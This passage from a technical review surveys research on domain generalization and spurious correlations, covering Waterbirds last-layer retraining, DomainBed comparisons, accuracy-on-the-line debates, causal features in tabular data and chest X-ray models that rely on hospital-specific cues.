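Matching only some of the domains may avoid the loss, but it did not improve accuracy by itself in a comparison across all four PACS domains. The network with experts averaged 89.1% accuracy with no matching, 87.1% when every expert had to match every pair of domains, and 89.0% when each expert mainly matched the classes and domains that the router sent to it. The average reached 90.9% only after Nguyen and colleagues added terms that made the router's choices more decisive and spread the work among the experts.

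### Retraining only the last layer

If a representation can contain unstable information without doing harm, shortcuts may come more from the final classifier. The best-known evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset on which the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56 of the 4,795 images. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

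*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* first tested whether such networks can recognize the birds at all. The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on several versions of the dataset, and tested it on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
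|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned the features it needed, but the background had more influence on its predictions when present.

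The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, leaves the features alone:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
3. From held-out data, build a small balanced set. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Pass these images through the extractor and train a new linear classifier on the representations, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero.
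5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The researchers compared the result with group DRO, which uses group labels to train the entire network. Besides Waterbirds, they used three other datasets. In CelebA, the network predicts whether hair is blond, and gender is the misleading cue. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the cue. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

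| Dataset | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The gain comes with lower accuracy where the cue still predicts the label. On Waterbirds, average accuracy at the training proportions fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method also requires someone to identify the misleading cue in advance and label it in the balanced set, so it cannot discover an unknown one.

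A second experiment used small networks without pretraining. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, and the harder picture determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new linear classifier could still distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy using the networks' representation. Its accuracy was much lower for cars and trucks, unless the training data included a few images in which the digit did not match the label.

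Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on whether a network relies on texture or shape. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the redrawn, texture-free photographs described earlier, the share of cue-conflict answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. A network trained entirely on those photographs reached 81%, so most of its preference for shape required different features.

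In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO learns better features than ordinary training by retraining the last layer of networks trained each way. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ordinary training. Afterward, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. No specialized method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore came from a better final layer.

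They also found a serious weakness in Waterbirds as evidence about learning. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% once it had a new last layer. Training the extractor on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, training the extractor on Waterbirds raised the figure from 94.0% to 94.3%. Most of the useful features were there before training on the biased data began. Networks that started from random weights did poorly, even with a new last layer.

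The Waterbirds result mainly shows that biased training leaves good pretrained features intact. It is much weaker evidence about whether a network would learn them from biased data in the first place. On CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays, training on the task did improve the features. But on the X-rays, a new last layer often brought no improvement, which Izmailov and colleagues take to mean that the original layer already weighted the features well.

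A good worst-group score also does not show that the classifier has stopped using the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the procedure on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain a patch that is a misleading cue. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

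### When the features themselves are at fault

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that a network can fail in a new domain even if no cue misled it in training. They first gave a student network good features to copy by training it to reproduce a pretrained teacher's representation of each training image. The teacher was a model such as CLIP, which performs well under many distribution shifts, and the student had the same architecture but random initial weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on images from the training distribution and from shifted ones.

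The students were about as accurate as their teachers on familiar images. On shifted images, they did better than ordinary networks but much worse than the teachers. After adjusting for accuracy on familiar images, they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers across the shifts based on ImageNet. They closed even less on wildlife photographs from new camera locations and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of image.

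Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading cues cannot explain the gap, because the student should have inherited any that the teacher's representation contained. The experiment also shows that an extractor can behave well on inputs resembling its training data and differently elsewhere, a possibility raised by the theory of IRM. It does not establish why the student differs. The teacher learned from a far more varied collection of images, and matching it on a narrower set does not determine how the student should represent other images.

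The proposed explanation is based on how individual units learn. Many networks use units that output zero unless their weighted input is positive. Suppose such a unit happens to start out responding mostly to one class. Whenever it fires on an image of that class, training moves its weights towards everything in the image, including the background. When it fires on an image of the other class, training moves its weights away from everything in that image. Backgrounds unrelated to the label would cancel out if the unit fired equally often on both classes, but it rarely fires on the other class, so they accumulate in its weights.

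For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both. A unit that fires on 90% of one class and 10% of the other, regardless of the background, receives an average push of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 towards the background and 0.025 away from it, for a net push of 0.2. A linear unit never switches off, so the two pushes are equal and the net push is 0.

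A unit that responds to both an intended feature and a background feature can fail when the background changes. Suppose each feature has a weight of 1. When both features are at 0.5, the unit's input is 1. If the background feature falls to −0.5 in a new domain, the input falls to 0 and the unit becomes inactive, even though the intended feature has not changed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, even when the intended features determine the label perfectly and the background is independent of it. The training loss approaches zero while the loss in the new domain stays high. They also prove that a linear network avoids the problem. The theorem assumes a severe shift, in which the average of every background feature changes sign. The evidence from deep networks is only suggestive. Units in the student networks responded selectively to certain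 classes, as the theory requires, and became less selective on shifted images, but many other faults could also make units less selective.

Contamination would be hard to detect with the stability test. The background has no link to the label in any training domain, so checking it as a possible cue would find nothing wrong. The contaminated unit would look unstable only if the training domains had noticeably different backgrounds.

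Retraining the last layer and feature contamination mostly concern different kinds of shift. In Waterbirds, the test images contain familiar birds and familiar kinds of background, combined in new proportions, and the balanced set includes every combination. The contamination theorem concerns backgrounds outside the range seen in training. The network trained only on grey backgrounds may have had trouble with unfamiliar backgrounds, since its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2% even though its training images contained no link between bird and background. But it may have picked up such a link from ImageNet.

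Pretraining may decide between the two. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that varied pretraining represents background features linearly rather than removing them, so that a linear classifier can subtract them. This would fit several results above. With pretrained features, a new classifier was enough on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, and the PACS network did best while its representation still revealed the domain. With features trained from scratch, much of the error on Camelyon17 could not be removed by any linear classifier. But pretraining also supplies more and better features, and none of these experiments separates that benefit from the conjectured one.

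### Disagreement among similarity measures

Claims that two networks learned "the same features" depend on how one measures similarity. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared three common approaches, each of which takes two representations of the same inputs:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each representation, then compares the two sets of similarities.
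- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each representation such that the two are as strongly correlated as possible, repeats this for further directions, and averages the correlations.
- The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what difference remains.

CKA, Procrustes and CCA distances can differ widely for the same change to a representation. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated directions, and values vary ten times as much along the first as along the second. Deleting the second direction gives a CKA distance of 0.00005, a squared Procrustes distance of 0.01 and a CCA distance of 0.5, on scales where 0 means identical. If the second direction was the one that encoded the label, the CKA distance would be close to 0 even though the representation no longer encoded the label.

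Something similar happened in BERT, a language model. Ding and colleagues deleted directions, starting with those that varied least, until the change exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. Measured by CKA, this took 97% of the directions, and by then the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured by a weighted version of CCA, it took about 55%, but that measure was too sensitive to the starting weights, rating the seventh layers of two copies as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

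*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when two representations have a CKA similarity close to 1, their Procrustes distance is small and linear regression can predict one well from the other. But regression can also predict one representation perfectly from another when their CKA similarity is close to 0. In a test on language data, *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that CKA, a weighted version of CKA, and Procrustes similarity correlated only weakly (between −0.22 and 0.28) with a separate measure of how stable a representation's geometry is.

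Ding and colleagues found that none of the similarity measures they could apply to image classifiers predicted robustness well. They trained 100 small classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested them on 19 kinds of corrupted image, such as noisy or low-contrast ones. For each kind, they compared the most accurate network with the others to see whether networks with more similar representations of ordinary images also had more similar accuracy on the corrupted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. The measures did better in one language test, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, but there the models' accuracy on the shifted data ranged from 0% to nearly 60%.

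## Comparisons across many models and datasets

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few networks on one or two datasets, where a single unusual cue can determine the result. Comparisons of hundreds or thousands of models can show whether models with more stable features are usually more accurate on new domains.

### Invariance methods against ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training under the same conditions. Its software, DomainBed, includes seven image datasets: coloured digits, rotated digits, PACS, DomainNet, photographs from four older collections (VLCS), everyday objects in four visual styles (Office-Home), and wild animals photographed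 by automatic cameras at four locations (Terra Incognita).

For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of method and held-out domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

The methods cover all three kinds of invariance. IRM encourages predictive invariance, while CORAL, MMD and DANN encourage marginal invariance. MMD uses a more general distance between distributions than CORAL. DANN trains a second network to recognize the domain and adjusts the representation to make that network less accurate. C-DANN does this within each class, which encourages class-conditional invariance.

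The researcher also has to choose among the 20 settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation: set aside part of each training domain and choose the network that is most accurate on these images.
- Leave-one-domain-out: leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out, and retrain on all of them.
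- Oracle: choose the network that is most accurate on a sample from the hidden domain. This requires labels that nobody would have in practice, but it indicates how much a better rule could gain.

These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
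| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain this, but acknowledge the same techniques might also improve the competing methods.

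On the coloured digits, scores depended heavily on the selection rule. Under training-domain validation, every method scored about 52%, although a network that followed shape would score 75%. When the hidden domain is the one where colour usually misleads, colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training images, so the rule picks a network that follows colour, which then scores about 10%. When either of the other domains is hidden, colour agrees with the label in about half of the training images, so even ordinary training produces a network that relies on shape and scores close to 75%. The three scores average 53%. Some of the 20 IRM networks may have ignored colour, but the rule would have rejected them for their lower training accuracy. With the oracle, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%.

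The other six datasets may contain no such misleading correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the domains in these datasets change how the images look but probably not how images relate to labels. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar contrast for medical data with planted cues. Domain generalization methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the misleading correlation was so strong that the ordinary model relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue.

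Pretraining on huge web datasets has since raised benchmark scores sharply. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out that recent methods combine pretrained features with new ones learned from the training domains, so it is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved. A fair comparison has to give ordinary training the same pretrained network. Under that condition, the full method of Nguyen and colleagues gained less than two points on PACS. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) still conclude from earlier comparisons that no method has substantially improved on ordinary training.

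### Accuracy on the line

One reason ordinary training is hard to beat is that whatever raises accuracy on the training distribution often raises it elsewhere. Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models and found an almost straight line between the two accuracies, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. To draw the line, researchers first convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The pattern holds if, for some positive constant a,

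probit(accuracy in training domains) ≈ a × probit(accuracy in new domain)

for every model. If this were always true, a researcher could choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy and ignore its features.

Higher accuracy on the training domain does not always come with higher accuracy on a new one. If grass appears with cows in the training data and with sheep in the new data, relying more on grass raises accuracy on the training data and lowers it on the new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from five hospitals. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting weights, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer 100 times, varying the random seed and the length of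 training. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the training hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one.

The differences in training accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for responding to the same directions in the representation. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracy. Accuracy in the old and new hospitals rose together up to a point, beyond which higher accuracy in the old hospitals went with lower accuracy in the new one.

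The pattern disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models trained for the maximum time and plotted all ten networks together. These models had nearly the same training accuracy, but their accuracy in the new hospital varied widely. Earlier studies had typically compared finished models with different architectures, which could easily have hidden a trade-off within each network.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships, of varying strength, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data in four of five other datasets, without using the penalty that forces classifiers to differ. This matters because classifiers trained with the penalty are a poor guide to how often the trade-off affects models in actual use. On Waterbirds and on research papers from different years, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data often peaked at different stages of training. In such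 cases, choosing models by training-domain validation, as in DomainBed, would reject the ones that do best on shifted data.

### What a benchmark with the line can reveal

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that a benchmark with a rising line cannot test whether models rely on spurious features. The coloured digits can illustrate the argument. Suppose a network follows colour on a randomly chosen share of the images and shape on the rest:

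| Share of images on which the network follows colour | Accuracy in training | New domain, colour agrees in 80% | New domain, colour agrees in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% | 10% |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A new domain exposes reliance on colour only if ignoring colour gives higher accuracy there than using it.
2. This requires colour's link to the label to reverse, or to weaken until colour is a worse guide than shape. In the first new domain, colour has become less reliable but still beats shape.
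3. When the link does weaken that far, greater reliance on colour raises training accuracy and lowers accuracy in the new domain, as in the last column. A rising line cannot then hold for all networks.
4. If the line does rise for all networks, the cue helps in both places. Ordinary training, which uses every helpful cue, is then the right method, and its success says nothing about domains where the cue misleads.

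Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the condition in step 2 in terms of non-causal correlations that reverse or become noisy enough in the new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues later audited leading benchmarks and found that most still had the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

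The argument explains why DomainBed could find no advantage for invariance methods even if networks rely heavily on shortcuts. It is less conclusive for an actual benchmark, because the definition covers every possible model and an audit covers only models that someone has trained. Suppose all the tested networks follow colour on half of the images and shape on the other half, where their accuracy ranges from 60% to 75%. Their accuracy then ranges from 72.5% to 80% in training, and from 35% to 42.5% in the domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. The two accuracies rise together even though every network has a serious fault, so the direction of the line would not reveal a problem, although the large drop between domains would.

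Average accuracy over the whole new domain can also hide a subset of images on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which images in the new domain each one classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, gives every image a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to make the correlation between training accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as negative as possible, with a penalty for selecting the wrong number of images. They then checked the correlation on models not used in the selection.

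These are the largest subsets they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Images or comments in the new domain | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of the images. This can happen if accuracy varies more on the remaining 23%. For example, a model that gains 10 points on those images and loses 1 point on the rest improves by about 1.5 points overall. The selected images also had some recognizable content. In Terra Incognita, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

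Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But a reversal doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it. Incorrect labels, or labels that follow different conventions in the new hospital, could have the same effect, because a better model would disagree with them more often. The share of images with a hidden reversal also varies a lot, and is only about 6% in PACS. The preprint's abstract describes the line as "often" an artefact of averaging, but the conference version weakens this to "can be", which the PACS result supports better.

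### Causal features in tabular data

Image benchmarks rarely allow a direct test of causal features, because nobody can list the causes among the pixels. Tables of personal data have named columns, which researchers can classify by causal role using medical and social research. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was already divided into domains.

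They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those with a plausible influence and those where influence may run both ways. In five tasks, they also identified anti-causal features. One task was to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, with domains defined by race:

- Causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
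- Arguably causal: these four plus obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise and others. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Anti-causal: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke and health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to obtain.

The main results come from about 42,000 models, including decision-tree models, neural networks and methods designed for domain generalization. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and new domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using the strictly causal features came last.

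Models with only causal features didn't generally have a smaller shift gap either. In seven tasks, they lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than models with all the features. They lost less in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because they always predicted the more common outcome. In seven of the 16 tasks, they did little more than predict the more common outcome.

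Nastl and Hardt could test adding anti-causal features to the causal ones in five tasks, and it improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. The same happens in the earlier skin-cancer example, where adding a stable symptom gives better predictions than using the causes alone. But on their own, the anti-causal features did about as well as a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

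Automated methods did not help. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary models using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features in only one of six tasks. To check whether a few misclassified features could explain the results, Nastl and Hardt added and removed single features and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none did better than using all the features, and the exceptions were all in one task.

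In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the causal features were often unstable across domains. They examined three of the datasets where causal features had done worst, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's link to the label changes between domains. Some of the largest changes were in features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race for predicting income, and age, income and disability for predicting public health insurance. For many features outside the causal set, the link changed little or not at all.

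If a causal mechanism is the same everywhere, they argue, such changes mean either that the features are not really causes or that unrecorded variables influence both them and the label. They also give a synthetic example in which all the features do worse:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the feature they call causal, r is a list of features they call non-causal, a and b are fixed weights, and the noise has variance 1. In the training data, s = 1. A linear model using both x and r outperforms a model using only x when s is also 1 in the new domain, but does worse when s is −1.

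Suppose x and r are independent, with mean 0, and b·r has variance 1. The model with only x has an average squared error of 2 whether s = 1 or s = −1. The model with all the features has an error of 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1, because it then adds b·r where it should subtract it. The two models have equal error at s = 1/2, so including the unstable features reduces error until their link to the label has lost half its strength.

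The example supports a claim about stability more than one about causes. In the equation, r helps determine y just as x does, so r is also a cause by the usual reading of such equations, and changing s alters the label's mechanism. If the sign of a changed instead, the model that uses only x would fail. The plots are also weaker evidence than they may appear, because Machlanski and colleagues examined only three datasets. A true cause can also look unstable when examined alone, as X₁ did in the skin-cancer example when the other cause shifted.

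Nastl and Hardt show that, on common tabular datasets, choosing features by expert opinion about causes makes predictions worse, including in new domains. As they acknowledge, this doesn't refute the theorems, which require the model to have all the direct causes. Machlanski and colleagues give a plausible reason for the failure, but it also makes the practical problem harder, because telling people to use the true causes is of little help if careful readers of the medical and social literature can't pick out the stable features. Neither group chose features by measured stability and then tested them on a domain not used in the choice, which would have tested more directly whether stable features generalize better.

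*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2026) attributes the advantage of using more features to unrecorded variables whose distribution differs between domains. Suppose poverty raises the risk of an illness from 10% to 30%, but the data do not record who is poor. If half the people in one town and a tenth in another are poor, people with identical records have an average risk of 20% in the first town and 12% in the second. Now add a column for food stamps, which do not cause the illness, and suppose that all poor people and no one else receive them. In both towns, the risk is then 30% for recipients and 10% for everyone else.

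The extra column improves predictive invariance but worsens the other two kinds, because recipients are more common in the first town, both overall and among people with the same diagnosis. Reddy and colleagues prove that this happens in general when a model adds features that are neither causes nor effects of the label but carry information about the hidden variable. A method that forces representations to match across domains would tend to discard these features.

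They also report accuracies for the three sets of features. These are the figures for XGBoost, a decision-tree model:

| Features | Training domains | New domains | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | −11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | −8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | −8.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from widening the strict causal set to include arguably causal features. For a small neural network, this wider set did slightly better in the new domains than the full set of features, 73.8% against 73.3%. The strict set may therefore do poorly as much because it leaves out real causes as because non-causal features are useful.

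### Predicting accuracy from invariance

Stability would still be useful if it could identify the better of two trained models without labels from the new domain. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version of this idea. The method makes ten altered copies of each unlabelled input, for example by shifting an image or replacing a few words, and runs the model on all 11 versions. Each input's score is the share of the 11 predictions that match the most common one, and the model's score is the average over all inputs. If nine of the 11 predictions for a photograph are "cow", the photograph scores 0.82, even if "cow" is incorrect.

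This resembles the firing-rate score of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it measures how stable the network's output is under small, chosen changes, not whether a feature relates to the label in the same way across domains.

Ng and colleagues compared the score with actual accuracy for 4,644 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. For ImageNet models on shifted photographs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.72 with the best set of alterations, so the more invariant of two models was also more accurate about 86% of the time. A method based on the models' confidence reached 0.70. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the correlation was 0.83 on product reviews.

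The correlation depends on the choice of alterations. On datasets of digits, it was 0.64 with a mixture of alterations but −0.32 with flipping and cropping, because a flipped or cropped digit may no longer have a clear label. The score can also rank models correctly while predicting their accuracy poorly. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, accuracy predictions based on it were wrong by about 30 points on average.

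A more basic weakness is that a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score for invariance. Ng and colleagues demonstrated this problem by training small networks to tell points inside a sphere from points outside it. Near the training data, more invariant networks were more accurate, but this correlation fell to about zero an eighth of the way around the sphere and became negative further away.

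Yu and colleagues later tested this score and nine other predictors on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They used a different rank correlation, Spearman's, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those above. These are some of the results for neighbourhood invariance:

| Test data | What differs from training | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 |
| PACS | Visual style | 0.83 |
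| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and similar damage | 0.82 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.36 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land only | −0.19 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.51 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Ill women only | −0.79 |

The score works well for the first three datasets, where the images look different but the links between features and labels probably change little. It fails on the groups where a cue is associated with the wrong label. Shifting or recolouring a photograph of a waterbird in a forest leaves the forest in place, so a network that relies on the background will give every version the same wrong label, landbird.

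The test groups for CelebA, Waterbirds and CheXpert each contain only one label, which alone might have distorted the score. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing each PACS category separately, and the correlations stayed between 0.76 and 0.85. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. However, the exact figures for the three groups are uncertain because each comes from 30 models with only six combinations of architecture and pretraining.

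None of the other nine predictors worked everywhere. One that compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the validation data had a correlation of 0.98 on damaged images and −0.96 on Waterbirds. Another, which measures how well the features separate the predicted classes, had correlations of 0.75 on Camelyon17 and 0.78 on CheXpert, but −0.85 on CivilComments. To tell whether a high score is a good or bad sign, a researcher would need to know whether the new domain reverses a cue the model relies on, which unlabelled data may not reveal.

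### Accuracy without the intended features, and the reverse

A model that relies on an unintended cue can still be accurate in new domains if the cue works there too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube doctors insert as treatment. Such a model could do well in any hospital that mostly takes X-rays after treatment. It would miss patients whose condition nobody has noticed yet, but if they make up 5% of the cases, this lowers the share of collapsed lungs it detects by only five percentage points.

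A non-causal feature can also legitimately improve accuracy by standing in for an unrecorded cause, as food stamps did for poverty. It helps only as long as it tracks that cause. If one town gave food stamps to everyone, receiving them would no longer distinguish poor people from the rest.

The reverse can happen because the intended features carry too little information. In predicting deaths in hospital, only five of 7,491 features met Nastl and Hardt's strict definition of a cause. Models using those five were stable because they hardly distinguished between patients.

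The effect of a genuine cause can change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. The one exception in their tests was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every set of features that did better than the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, although the skill clearly affects whether the student gets the answer right. They could not explain why removing it helped.

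## Medical models moved between hospitals

When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, scanners and record-keeping change at once, and nobody has a full list of the differences. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published large collections of them. The usual score is the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above patients without it.

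### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested them on new patients from these hospitals and on patients from a third system, in Indiana. These are the AUROCs for detecting pneumonia:

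| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's X-rays did significantly worse on those from the other training hospital. The Indiana scores are much less certain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

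Within each hospital, the network with the highest score, 0.931, was about as good as one trained there alone. Its higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases, while NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the pooled data, but it can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it within either hospital or in Indiana.

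Another network, trained to recognize the hospital, correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians mark left or right with metal tokens that differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish without error between portable X-rays from the wards and those from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Training and using a model in a single hospital therefore does not prevent it from relying on where an X-ray was taken.

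Features can reveal the hospital and still work well elsewhere, as on Camelyon17, so Zech and colleagues also tested reliance directly. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
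| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks did better on the pooled data and worse in Indiana when a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The individual Indiana scores are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

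In the first table, though, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest gap between its pooled score and its Indiana score, and also the highest Indiana score. It was trained on far more X-rays than the networks in the second table. A network's score can therefore drop a lot at a new hospital and still be the best available there.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

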